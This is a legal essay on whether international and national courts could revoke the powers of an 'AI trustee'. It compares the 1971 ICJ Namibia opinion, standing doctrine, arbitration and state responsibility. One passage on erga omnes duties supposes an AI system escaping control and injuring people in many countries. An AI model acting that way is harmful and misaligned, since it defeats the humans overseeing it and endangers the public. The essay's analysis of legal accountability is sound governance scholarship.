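In resolution 2145, adopted on 27 October 1966, the General Assembly declared that South Africa had failed in its obligations to the inhabitants of South West Africa and had in fact "disavowed the Mandate". The Assembly therefore terminated the mandate, declared that South Africa had no other right to administer the territory, and made the UN directly responsible for it. In 1967 the Assembly created a council to run the territory, but South Africa never let the council govern.

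The Assembly had no means of making South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council. In 1969 the Council called on South Africa to withdraw at once and later set a deadline of 4 October that year. South Africa ignored both. In resolution 276, in 1970, the Council declared that South Africa's continued presence was illegal and that everything it had done for the territory since the mandate ended was invalid. It also called on other states to avoid dealings inconsistent with this. Six months later the Council asked the ICJ what legal consequences South Africa's continued presence had for states.

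The removal was thus an entirely political decision. The Court's final judgment in the case had favored South Africa, and the Court had never ruled on whether South Africa had breached its duty to the inhabitants, although Mbanefo had found a breach in his dissent.

### What the Court advised in 1971

South Africa and France argued that the General Assembly had exceeded its powers. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the International Court of Justice said it has no general power to review the decisions of UN bodies, but it examined the objections because it needed to know whether the mandate had ended.

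The mandate did not mention revocation, but the judges reasoned that it was a kind of treaty, and that general international law lets one side end a treaty if the other commits a material breach. Because this right comes from general law and not from the treaty itself, a treaty's silence does not exclude it. The judges took their definition of a material breach from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires either a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. The Assembly had found both. There is an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, since otherwise one state's cruelty could release another from its duty to be humane, but it did not apply here.

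South Africa replied that the founders had deliberately made mandates irrevocable. Wilson's draft had let the inhabitants appeal to the League for a different governing state, but the final Covenant left this out. The Court thought Wilson had taken revocation for granted and that the founders had dropped only his special procedure. It also quoted a plan from 1918 that would have let the League remove a mandate after "flagrant and prolonged abuse" and give it to another state. Jan Smuts, who became South Africa's prime minister the following year, wrote the plan, although he was writing about other territories.

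South Africa had a vote in the League's Council, so if the Council had to be unanimous, South Africa could have vetoed its own removal. The Court briefly dismissed this objection, saying that ending a relationship because of a wrong does not require the wrongdoer's consent.

### Who had the power to revoke

The Court held that the power to remove a trustee belonged to the supervisor. The League of Nations had supervised the mandates, the UN had succeeded it, and the General Assembly exercised the UN's supervision.

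The Court used its 1966 judgment, which had favored South Africa, to support South Africa's removal. It had held in 1966 that individual states could not enforce the conduct provisions because enforcement was a matter between the governing state and the League's political organs. South Africa now objected that the Assembly, as a political body, could not make what amounted to a judicial finding. The Court replied that if neither states nor political organs could act, there would be no remedy for the most serious breaches.

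The two decisions are in tension, however. In 1966 the Court said that the mandate system deliberately prevented the Council from imposing its views on the governing states. In 1971 it said that the Council had only agreed not to interfere in day-to-day administration, and could intervene after a fundamental breach. Two judges dissented in 1971, both of whom had voted to reject the claim in 1966. According to the Court's summary of their opinions, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice thought that nobody had validly revoked the mandate, so it still bound South Africa. André Gros also rejected the legal effect that the majority gave to the Assembly's resolution, but thought that South Africa should negotiate to place the territory under UN trusteeship.

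Their doubts are understandable, since the General Assembly can usually only make recommendations, and here it ended a state's right to govern a territory. The majority answered that the Assembly can make binding determinations in particular cases within its competence, and that supervising this mandate was one of them. This reasoning is persuasive for a body that had inherited a supervisor's role, but it gives the Assembly no power over trustees it does not supervise.

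South Africa's breach was unusually easy to prove. South Africa objected that the Assembly had acted without a detailed investigation, and it offered to give the Court more evidence of its good intentions and to hold a vote among the inhabitants. The judges declined both offers. South Africa had plainly refused to report, and it had published its apartheid laws. Laws that denied people basic rights because of their race violated the UN Charter whatever South Africa intended, so the Court did not need to study their effects. An AI trustee's misconduct might be much harder to detect, because outsiders may not know what a system can do or who has been using it. A treaty could make a breach easier to prove by requiring regular reports and inspections and treating refusal of either as a material breach.

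### What other states had to do

By 13 votes to 2, the Court advised that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia immediately. By 11 votes to 4, it advised that UN members had to recognise that South Africa's presence was illegal and that its acts for Namibia were invalid. They also had to avoid any dealings that implied otherwise or supported its presence. The Court added that states outside the UN should assist. Judges Sture Petrén and Charles Onyeama voted for the first conclusion but not the others, because they thought the majority had made the duties of other states too broad.

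In practice, UN members had to:

- make no treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia, and stop applying existing two-way treaties that required active cooperation there;
- send no consuls to Namibia and withdraw any who were already there;
- avoid economic dealings that might strengthen South Africa's hold on the territory.

As an exception, the Court let states recognise births, deaths and marriages that South African officials had registered, because ignoring these would hurt only the inhabitants. Humanitarian treaties could also continue to apply. If an AI trustee's systems ran hospitals or power grids, other states might refuse to sign new contracts with it or sell it chips, but they would need a similar exception for services that people could not safely lose suddenly.

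The Court left any further pressure to the Security Council and noted that declaring a situation illegal does not by itself end it. South Africa kept control for almost nineteen more years.

### What an AI trustee lacks

The General Assembly could remove South Africa because the trustee already had a supervisor it was legally bound to obey. An AI trustee would have no such supervisor today, because no international body has the right to receive its reports, judge its conduct and end its powers. If the Assembly declared that a company had forfeited control of its models, the 1971 opinion would give that declaration little support, because the company never received its powers from the UN or from any body the UN replaced.

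Ownership is another difference between South Africa's mandate over Namibia and a company's control of AI. South Africa's authority over the territory came only from the mandate, so it had no right to stay when the mandate ended. It claimed a separate right based on its military conquest, its long occupation and the benefits to the inhabitants, but the Court refused to let a state that held land in trust claim it on other grounds. A company that has built an AI system owns it under ordinary national law, whether or not it has also promised to use it for humanity. If that promise ended, the company would keep the system and no longer have the duty. Revocation would work as it did in the 1971 case only if the trustee held the technology solely under the trust, and the trust's terms transferred it to a successor when the trust ended.

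South Africa received South West Africa, a former German territory, from the League of Nations, which could attach conditions. A government that develops advanced AI itself, or takes it over from a company on its own soil, has not received it from other states and does not have to account to them for it, unless it agrees by treaty to hold the technology in trust.

### Asking the Court for advice

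The 1971 case did not need the consent described in the previous section because it was a request for an advisory opinion. Under Article 65 of the Court's Statute, the judges may give an advisory opinion on a legal question if an authorised body asks for one. Article 96 of the UN Charter authorises the General Assembly and the Security Council to ask about any legal question. The Assembly can also authorise other UN organs and specialised agencies, but only for questions within the scope of their own work. In 1996 the Court refused the World Health Organization's request for an opinion on the legality of using nuclear weapons because the question was outside the organisation's work. States, companies and individuals cannot request an advisory opinion.

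The body requesting an opinion votes on the exact wording of the question and sends it to the Court with the relevant documents. The Court then invites states to comment. In 1970 and 1971, the UN's Secretary-General and twelve states sent written statements or letters, and the judges heard oral arguments at 23 public sittings. The opinion came less than eleven months after the Security Council's vote, whereas the claim by Ethiopia and Liberia had taken more than five and a half years.

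South Africa argued that the Court should refuse to answer because the question was really about its dispute with other states. It relied on *Eastern Carelia*, a 1920s case in which the Permanent Court had declined to advise on a dispute between two states. The ICJ replied that one of those states had not belonged to the League and had not appeared before the Court. South Africa, by contrast, had accepted Article 96 of the UN Charter when it joined the UN, and it had argued its case in full. The judges added that the Court should not, in principle, refuse a request without compelling reasons.

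This route gives the trustee fewer protections than an ordinary case would. A state that is party to a case can normally choose a judge if none of its nationality is on the bench, as South Africa did in the 1960s. In 1971 the Court refused to allow this, holding that the request for an advisory opinion did not concern a dispute pending between states. It also rejected South Africa's objections to three judges who had earlier dealt with the territory as diplomats at the UN. Five judges criticised some of these decisions, including Hardy Dillard, who agreed with all of the Court's conclusions. A government that lost control of its AI after a similar hearing could plausibly complain that the hearing was unfair.

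The General Assembly could ask the Court a legal question about an AI trustee. It would need only a majority vote, and no state could veto the request. The United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* lists five requests the Assembly has made since 1994. They concern nuclear weapons, Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, Kosovo's declaration of independence, climate change, and Israel's obligations towards the UN and other organisations. The Assembly made at least one of these requests, on Kosovo, because the Security Council was deadlocked.

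The usefulness of the Court's answer would depend on the law that exists when the Assembly asks. Today the Assembly could ask what duties a state has if a company on its territory controls AI that could harm people elsewhere. The Court might find duties to prevent harm or protect human rights, but these would be duties to regulate the company, and it is hard to see how they would give anyone the power to replace its directors. If states had first created a trust by treaty and given a supervisor the power to revoke it, the Assembly could ask whether a particular revocation was valid, which is close to the question the Court answered in 1971.

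Even then, the opinion would not bind the trustee. In 1971, UN members had a duty to treat South Africa's presence as illegal because of Security Council decisions, which the Court held to be binding under Article 25 of the Charter. The Council could take those decisions only because none of its five permanent members vetoed them. If the AI trustee were the United States or China, or a company that either government wanted to protect, that government could veto any such decision. The General Assembly would still have the Court's opinion, but the trustee could reply, as South Africa did in 1950, that it was only advice.

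## Can an international court reach a company or an international organisation?

Ethiopia and Liberia could at least sue South Africa at the ICJ, because it was a state. Nobody could sue OpenAI, Anthropic or an international AI agency there, because Article 34 of the Court's Statute allows only states to be parties to cases. A company could not be a defendant even if it consented.

The International Court of Justice cannot hear applications from individuals, non-governmental organisations, corporations or any other private body, according to its flyer *The Court at a glance*. If a state wrongs a foreign national, including a company, the national's government can take up the case as a dispute between the two states. No equivalent rule lets anyone sue a state simply because one of its companies has committed a wrong.

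International organisations have a slightly larger role, though they still cannot sue or be sued there. The judges may ask them for information, and the registrar must send an organisation the written pleadings if a case depends on the meaning of its founding treaty.

### Criminal courts

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. At the conference in Rome that created it in 1998, France proposed that it try companies too. The delegates could not agree and limited the court to "natural persons", meaning human beings. A trustee's directors would therefore have to be tried individually for one of those four crimes, which do not include keeping the benefits of AI for a few investors. The judges could imprison a convicted director, impose a fine and confiscate any gains from the crime, but they could not appoint a replacement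 or transfer control of a model.

In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted thirteen officials from the German chemical company IG Farben of plunder, slave labour or both. The occupying powers had already seized the company from its managers in 1945, by decree and without involving a court.

An international criminal tribunal has punished a company at least once. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which tried people accused of killing the former prime minister Rafik Hariri, decided in 2014 that it could punish companies for contempt. Two years later it fined the publisher of the newspaper *Al-Akhbar* €6,000 for printing details of alleged confidential witnesses.

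Most national legal systems can convict a company of a crime, but international criminal law cannot, as the ILA Reporter explains. The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would change that by giving a new African court jurisdiction over every "legal person" except states. A prosecutor could prove a company's intention by showing that an act was company policy, and its knowledge by adding together what different employees knew. The second rule would be useful against an AI company in which one team knows what a system can do and another knows who is using it. The protocol covers fourteen crimes, including corruption and the illicit exploitation of natural resources, but not betrayal of a trust. The penalties for a company are fines and confiscation.

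The Malabo Protocol is not in force. It needs fifteen ratifications and had only one in July 2026, according to Amnesty International's *20 Years of the African Court* (2026). That one came from Angola, which deposited it on 31 May 2024 (Schettini, *Is It Time to Reconsider the Creation of an African Criminal Court?*, 2026). The 2008 protocol that it amends had eight of its fifteen after eighteen years. Even if the new court opens, it will be unable to charge serving heads of state or senior officials, under an immunity clause that Schettini describes as contested. The court might therefore have jurisdiction over a company that held AI in trust, but it could not charge a serving president who did.

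Companies appear far more often before the European Union's courts in Luxembourg, usually to challenge European Commission decisions. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the provider to withdraw the model from the EU market. The courts can annul these decisions and change the amount of a fine. They are probably the most powerful international courts for an AI company today, but a trustee that lost the European market would keep its directors, chips and model.

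The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, also hears cases involving private companies, but only about deep-seabed mining.

### Arbitration

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties usually choose and pay. They can bind a company, provided that it has agreed.

More than 2,000 investment treaties let a foreign company take a state to arbitration, typically for seizing or ruining its investment. The treaty contains the state's standing offer to arbitrate, which the company accepts by suing. The company makes no such offer, so the state cannot normally start a case under the treaty. It has to wait until the company sues and then try a counterclaim.

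Argentina brought a counterclaim against Urbaser, a Spanish shareholder in a company that ran water and sewerage services in Greater Buenos Aires. It argued that a failure to make promised investments had violated people's right to water. In 2016 the arbitrators decided that they could hear the counterclaim, but they rejected it because they found that international law did not oblige the investor to supply water. Ecuador won its counterclaim against the American oil company Burlington in 2017, when another tribunal awarded it about $42 million for damage to the environment and infrastructure. But Ecuador had relied on its own national law, and Burlington had agreed that the tribunal could hear the counterclaim.

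These treaties are more likely to protect an AI trustee than to threaten it. If a government replaced a company's directors and transferred its models to someone else, foreign shareholders covered by such a treaty could claim compensation for expropriation.

A company can also accept arbitration by contract. The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, drafted under the former ICJ judge Bruno Simma and published in December 2019, provide a procedure for this. They adapt the UN's standard rules for commercial arbitration. Changes include more public proceedings and an explicit statement that arbitrators may order restitution, specific performance (doing what was promised) or guarantees against repetition, as well as money. Arbitrators have jurisdiction under the rules only if the company has agreed to use them.

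Many clothing brands accepted a comparable commitment after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. They signed an agreement with trade unions that required them to pay for safer factories and let the unions take a brand to arbitration. Two global union federations brought cases against two brands in 2016, and both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million. The brands signed when public anger was at its height, and that may also be the best time to ask an AI company to accept arbitration.

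An AI company could make an arbitration agreement and add a clause to its charter under which directors lose their seats if arbitrators find a serious breach, so the arbitrators would not have to order the removal themselves. But shareholders who had not agreed to the arbitration might challenge the result, and whether arbitrators can determine who sits on a board at all depends on the law where the company is incorporated. Whoever can amend the charter could also delete the clause, unless somebody independent has to approve the change.

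### Suing the home state instead

A claimant that cannot sue a company might sue the company's home state. It would have to show either that the company's conduct counts as the state's own, which is called attribution, or that the state broke a duty of its own by failing to control the company.

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the rules on attribution, which determine when conduct counts as an act of a state, in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Anything a government department does counts. A company's conduct counts if the company was using governmental powers given to it by law, if it acted on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control, or if the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. It does not count merely because the company is incorporated in the state, receives public money or is even owned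 by the state.

The ICJ applies the test of control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it refused to treat their abuses as American acts without proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. A government that bought a company's AI and publicly treated the company's success as a national interest would fall far short of this test, but one that directed how the company used its models would come much closer.

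The Tehran hostage case shows the difference between attributing other people's acts to a state and holding the state responsible for its own failure to act. Militants seized the American embassy on 4 November 1979. The ICJ found no proof that they were acting for the Iranian state at first, so it did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. But Iran was responsible from the first day for doing nothing to protect the embassy, which it had a duty to protect. On 17 November Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation, and the Court treated the occupation from then on as an act of the state.

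Lawyers call this kind of duty due diligence. A state must take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but it does not have to succeed.

### The climate opinion

In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ said that states' duty of due diligence includes regulating private companies. Some states had argued that they could not be responsible for private emissions. According to the text circulated by the United Nations, the Court answered that those emissions need not be attributed to a state, because the state is responsible for its own failure to take the necessary regulatory and legislative measures. A state may also break its duties by subsidising fossil fuels or granting licences to explore for them.

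Two other parts of the opinion would help a claimant in an AI case. The Court said that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if it causes no harm, since causation matters only when somebody claims reparation. A claimant might therefore be able to complain about reckless regulation before a disaster. The Court also said that a claimant may pursue one responsible state without the others, which would matter if several countries had let their companies rush to develop AI.

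The Court did not, however, say that companies have climate duties of their own, and it gave little detail about what states must make them do, as Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) points out. Three weeks before the opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had listed specific laws that states must pass and called for stricter supervision of the companies that create the most risk. A comment published by the University of Auckland suggests that the ICJ's restraint may be an advantage, because it keeps attention on governments, which owe most of the duties in international law.

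For AI, the missing detail is a serious weakness. In the climate case, the judges could rely on several widely ratified treaties, a customary duty to prevent serious environmental harm and decades of scientific reports. A court deciding how strictly California or London should supervise an AI developer would have far less law and evidence to rely on.

### Must states regulate AI already?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under it, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. They also rely on the right to life, which requires states not only to refrain from killing people but also to protect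 them from foreseeable threats. They argue that together these rules oblige a state to act whether a public or a private body is building the AI, even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is. They accept that the companies have no such duty under current human rights law.

The part about the right to life is more convincing. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must regulate dangerous activities, such as running waste sites and reservoirs near people's homes. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that a state can violate the right to life by ignoring a threat even if nobody dies. A duty to license and supervise dangerous AI would fit this pattern. But extinction by AI is a less familiar danger than a reservoir, and it threatens everyone rather than a known group of people.

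Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders in which the Committee considered sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. The case supports them less than it appears to, because the Committee rejected the islanders' claim under the right to life, though it upheld their complaint about their homes and culture. It rejected the claim partly because Australia still had time to protect them. An AI company's home state could make the same argument about any danger still some years away.

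The status of the precautionary principle is also uncertain. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker reading, on which the principle permits restrictions but does not require them. The ICJ refused to use precaution to shift the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay. Druzin and colleagues also concede that, outside human rights law, it might be hard to find an international tribunal with jurisdiction to decide what precaution requires for AI.

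Even if Druzin and colleagues are right about all of this, their argument concerns danger to life, while a trustee's central duty is loyalty. A company that ran perfectly safe AI but kept nearly all the benefits for its owners would betray humanity as a trustee without threatening anyone's right to life. Its home state would not have broken any duty that Druzin and colleagues identify.

### An order to the state

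Suppose Iceland somehow got its case against the United States before the ICJ and won by showing that the United States had failed to supervise the Californian company that kept its best AI for its investors' businesses. The Court could declare the breach, order the United States to end it and require guarantees that it would not happen again. According to the climate opinion, ending a breach may require a state to revoke laws or administrative decisions. But the Court would direct all of these orders to the US government, not to the company's directors.

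The government would also have some choice about how to comply. In 2004, the ICJ found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners on death row about their right to contact their consulate. Mexico wanted their convictions and sentences annulled, but the Court ordered the United States only to have its courts review them, "by means of its own choosing". Iceland might likewise ask for new directors and get only an order for better supervision. Druzin and colleagues note that human rights bodies also let states choose appropriate means of complying, so a licensing law might be enough.

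The Court does sometimes order a particular result. In 2002 it ordered Belgium to cancel, by a method of its choosing, an arrest warrant that a Belgian judge had issued for the Congolese foreign minister, because the warrant itself violated the minister's immunity. If a treaty obliged a state to replace an AI trustee's directors after a serious breach, and the state refused, the Court could in principle order the state to do so. This is probably the closest the ICJ could come to removing a company as trustee. It would require both a treaty that does not exist and a government willing to carry out the order.

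A home state may be unwilling to act. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies, and that states outside the EU have avoided new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. He compares today's large technology companies with the East India Company, which had its own army. That comparison also offers some hope that a home state would act, since the British Parliament took the government of India away from the company in 1858. But Parliament did so after a great rebellion, and it gave control to the Crown rather than to the Indians.

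### International organisations

If states gave control of advanced AI to an international organisation, an ICJ advisory opinion might achieve more than it could against a company, because the organisation's members could act on it. In 1959 the members of what is now the International Maritime Organization elected its Maritime Safety Committee and left out Liberia and Panama. The founding treaty reserved at least eight seats for the largest ship-owning nations, and both countries qualified by registered tonnage. The organisation asked the ICJ for advice, and in 1960 the judges concluded, by nine votes to five, that the members had not set up the committee as the treaty required. The following year the members dissolved the committee and elected a new one that included Liberia and Panama.

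An opinion of the Court thus led an international organisation to replace one of its committees within about a year. The case was easy because the judges had to decide who belonged on the committee, not whether its members had behaved badly, and because the organisation had asked for the advice and was ready to follow it.

States can also promise in advance to follow such advice. Under the 1946 treaty on the UN's immunities, the UN and a member state must accept the ICJ's opinion on a dispute between them as decisive. A treaty creating an AI organisation could include the same promise and extend it to disputes about removing the people in charge.

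National courts are a poor alternative, because international organisations usually have immunity from being sued. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a base of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, whose sewage had contaminated a river. The disease killed roughly 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, in *Georges v. United Nations*. They argued that the UN had forfeited its immunity by refusing to consider their claims, since the 1946 treaty requires it to provide some way of settling private claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the UN's immunity does not depend on whether it meets that requirement.

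Other organisations may have less protection. *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* concerned a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India, for which the corporation, part of the World Bank Group, had lent $450 million. Local fishermen and farmers said the plant had damaged their fishing grounds and water. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that the American statute on international organisations gives them only the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over some commercial activities. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that their case was really about conduct in India, not commercial activity in the United States. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

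An AI organisation that sold its services from California might therefore be easier to sue than the UN, unless its founding treaty gave it wider immunity. Even then, a claim like the villagers' leads to damages or an order about the harm. A judge in one country would be going much further by dismissing the head of an organisation that belongs to all its member states.

### The case of José Bustani

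Immunity also stops employees of international organisations from suing their employer in national courts, so these organisations have set up special tribunals for staff complaints. The best known is the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which covers dozens of organisations. In 2003 it reviewed the dismissal of one organisation's head.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The United States accused him of mismanagement and campaigned for his removal. Bustani believed the real reason was his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. On 22 April 2002 the member states voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss him about three years before his term was due to end.

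Bustani complained to the tribunal, and the organisation replied that the judges could not review a decision of its highest political body. In judgment 2232 the judges held that they could, because a Director-General is an official with terms of appointment, like other staff. They set the decision aside because international civil servants need to be independent, and would not be if member states could dismiss them at will, on vague grounds and without a fair procedure. The tribunal awarded Bustani the pay he had lost for the rest of his term, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and by then his successor had been in office for about a year.

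The reasoning would protect an honest head of an AI organisation from a powerful member that wanted someone more compliant. It would also protect a bad head from hasty dismissal, so the members would need to write down the grounds for removal and give the accused a proper hearing. But only officials, and people who claim through them, can bring a case to this tribunal, so Bustani could challenge his own removal, but a victim of chemical weapons could not have asked the judges to remove him.

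## Who would be allowed to bring the claim?

Most courts are open to more people than José Bustani's tribunal was, but they usually give standing only to those who have suffered an injury of their own. An AI trustee that kept its best systems for its investors' businesses would wrong about eight billion people in much the same way. If a court required each of them to show an injury different from everybody else's, it might find that nobody could sue.

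In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), the US Supreme Court accepted that people could have standing to sue over an injury that many others shared. Law students had challenged an increase in railway freight charges, which they said would discourage recycling and spoil the parks they used. The Court reasoned that if widely shared injuries did not count, nobody could challenge the most harmful government actions. The Court has since become much stricter about standing, and courts elsewhere disagree about whether an injury that everyone shares is enough.

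### States that sue on behalf of others

Ethiopia and Liberia lost at the ICJ in 1966 because the Court found that South Africa did not owe them the duties they wanted to enforce. Four years later, in *Barcelona Traction*, the Court said that a state owes some duties to every other state. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a power company that operated in Catalonia, and it lost because the company was Canadian, so only Canada could sue for it. The judges distinguished a state's duties towards another state's investors from its duties towards the international community as a whole, such as those arising from the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. They said that every state has a legal interest in protecting the rights involved.

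Lawyers call such a duty *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all". A duty that each member of a treaty owes to all the other members is *erga omnes partes*.

Belgium was more successful in 2012, in a case against Senegal. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, was living in Senegal, and victims accused him of torture on a huge scale. Both countries had joined the Convention against Torture, which requires members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers, and Senegal had done neither. Belgium said it had a special interest because one of the complainants in its courts was a Belgian of Chadian origin. The ICJ saw no need to decide that point, since every member of the convention had a common interest in Senegal's compliance. A special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016.

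Gambia had no special link to the Rohingya when it sued Myanmar in November 2019, alleging genocide against them. Myanmar argued that only an injured state could sue, and that the victims were not Gambian. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments by 15 votes to 1 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022). It held that all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may sue another. If the Court required a special interest, "in many situations no State would be in a position to make a claim". The victims' nationality did not matter either, because governments that commit genocide often do so against their own nationals.

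Myanmar also argued that the natural claimant was Bangladesh, which had received most of the refugees. Bangladesh had a reservation to the convention's jurisdiction clause, and Myanmar said that this should stop less affected states from suing too. The Court held that Bangladesh's reservation did not limit any other state's right to sue. It also dismissed the complaint that Gambia was only a front for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mainly Muslim countries that supported the case. A small state that could not afford to sue over an AI trustee might therefore be able to accept help from an international organisation.

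In November 2026, the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It also ruled that Gambia could seek reparation for the victims. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) notes that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. Myanmar must allow the Rohingya to return safely, reunite displaced families, and pay compensation where it cannot restore what people lost, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) adds that Myanmar must report on its measures within two years.

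A state that sued over an AI trustee would also want a remedy for other people. Without an injury of its own, it could ask for an end to the breach, guarantees against repetition, and reparation for the beneficiaries. Removal fits best as a guarantee against repetition. In the Myanmar case, the judges considered the nature of the duty, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition when deciding whether to order guarantees. They found a risk partly because Myanmar kept denying that it had done any harm. A court could sensibly consider the same factors before leaving a trustee in charge.

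But the judges refused Gambia's most ambitious request, an order that Myanmar give citizenship to all Rohingya. They considered this beyond what was appropriate, though two of them criticised the refusal. A court this cautious about telling a state who its citizens are would probably also hesitate to tell it who should control its most valuable technology.

### Standing without consent, or without a duty

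An obligation owed to all can give a state standing, but Jackson and Paddeu (2026) explain in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* that the state can start a case only if the court also has jurisdiction. Sudan had the same common interest as Gambia, but the UAE's reservation still ended Sudan's case. Jackson and Paddeu suspect that claimants rely on treaties more often than on customary law mainly because treaties contain jurisdiction clauses.

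The claimant must also identify a duty that the other state has breached. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion may help, because it found a duty owed to all that did not depend on a treaty. The Court said that all states have a common interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. States therefore owe everyone a duty under customary law to prevent significant cross-border harm from greenhouse gases.

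It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. The Court said only that "certain" rules about global common goods may produce such duties, and Jackson and Paddeu complain that it gave no method for identifying those rules. They quote the late ICJ judge James Crawford, who asked which international obligations do not in some sense protect a collective interest. If an AI system could escape control and injure people in many countries, a duty to prevent that would resemble the climate duty fairly closely, especially if Druzin and colleagues are right that states must already regulate such dangers. A duty to share AI's benefits would be harder to derive this way because a model, unlike the atmosphere, is a company's property.

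A treaty that created such a duty could also state that each member owes it to all the others, so judges would not have to infer this from the treaty's general purpose.

### A teacher in Nairobi

Suppose a teacher in Nairobi learns that the Californian company has an AI system for diagnosing rare diseases, but supplies it only to clinics that its investors own. Human rights courts hear claims against states, so she would have to bring her claim against the United States for failing to control the company. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear that claim, because the United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States also has not accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights or the UN Human Rights Committee's procedure for individual complaints. African human rights bodies could consider a complaint against Kenya, but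 Kenya does not control the company.

If the company moved to London, the European Court of Human Rights could at least hear cases against the government responsible for supervising it. The teacher would still have to overcome two judgments of 9 April 2024.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes heatwaves more dangerous for people their age. The European Convention lets a person complain only as a victim of a breach, not on behalf of the public. Since climate change affects everyone to some degree, the Court set a high threshold for individuals. An applicant must face particularly intense exposure to its effects, with significant consequences, and have a pressing need for individual protection because protective measures are missing or inadequate.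 None of the four women met this test.

The association succeeded under a separate test. An association may bring a climate case if:

- it is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there;
- its stated purposes include defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country;
- it is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people there who face specific threats from climate change.

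The association did not have to show that any of its members would have qualified as victims. It won by 16 votes to 1 on the right to respect for private and family life.

The teacher would have difficulty meeting the test for individuals because nearly everyone else also lacks the diagnostic system. She would have a better argument if she had a disease that no available doctor could identify without the system. Even then, she would have to show that the Convention gave her a right to it, which is doubtful.

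An association would have trouble too. A British group could try to represent people in Britain, but under the test it could not represent a teacher in Kenya. The Court also might not apply the test to AI. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), about the dumping and burning of toxic waste near Naples, it refused to give associations the standing it had allowed for climate change.

*Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* presents the more basic obstacle. Six young people in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of 33 countries. They argued that the other 32 governments controlled their interests by deciding how much carbon to emit. The Strasbourg court held that jurisdiction depends on control over a person or a territory, not over a person's interests, so the applicants came within the jurisdiction of Portugal alone, where they lived. It reasoned that a broader rule would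 let people almost anywhere bring climate claims against any member state. The complaint against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not first tried the Portuguese courts.

The teacher would very likely lose for the same reason. A company in London might greatly affect her prospects, but Britain does not control her or Nairobi. Most beneficiaries of an AI trustee live outside its home state, so this rule would exclude them.

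Other courts have been more willing to consider harm abroad. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court said that people harmed by cross-border pollution can fall within the jurisdiction of the state where it began, if that state had effective control over the activity. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court accepted climate complaints from people in Bangladesh and Nepal because it could not rule out that the German state owed them protection. It then rejected their claims on the merits, although other complainants, who lived in Germany, won in part. These decisions concerned physical harm from emissions, so they would support a claim about dangerous AI better than the teacher's claim about access.

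### National courts that want a special injury

The teacher could sue in the United States whatever her nationality, but she would have to show an injury. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a claimant in a federal court needs an injury that is concrete, particular to the claimant, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a judgment must be likely to remedy it. In *Lujan*, conservationists challenged a rule that let American agencies support foreign building projects without checking the effect on endangered species. Two of them had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back one day to see the animals. The Supreme Court found these plans too vague to show an imminent injury. It added that Congress cannot give everyone the right to sue merely because the government is breaking the law.

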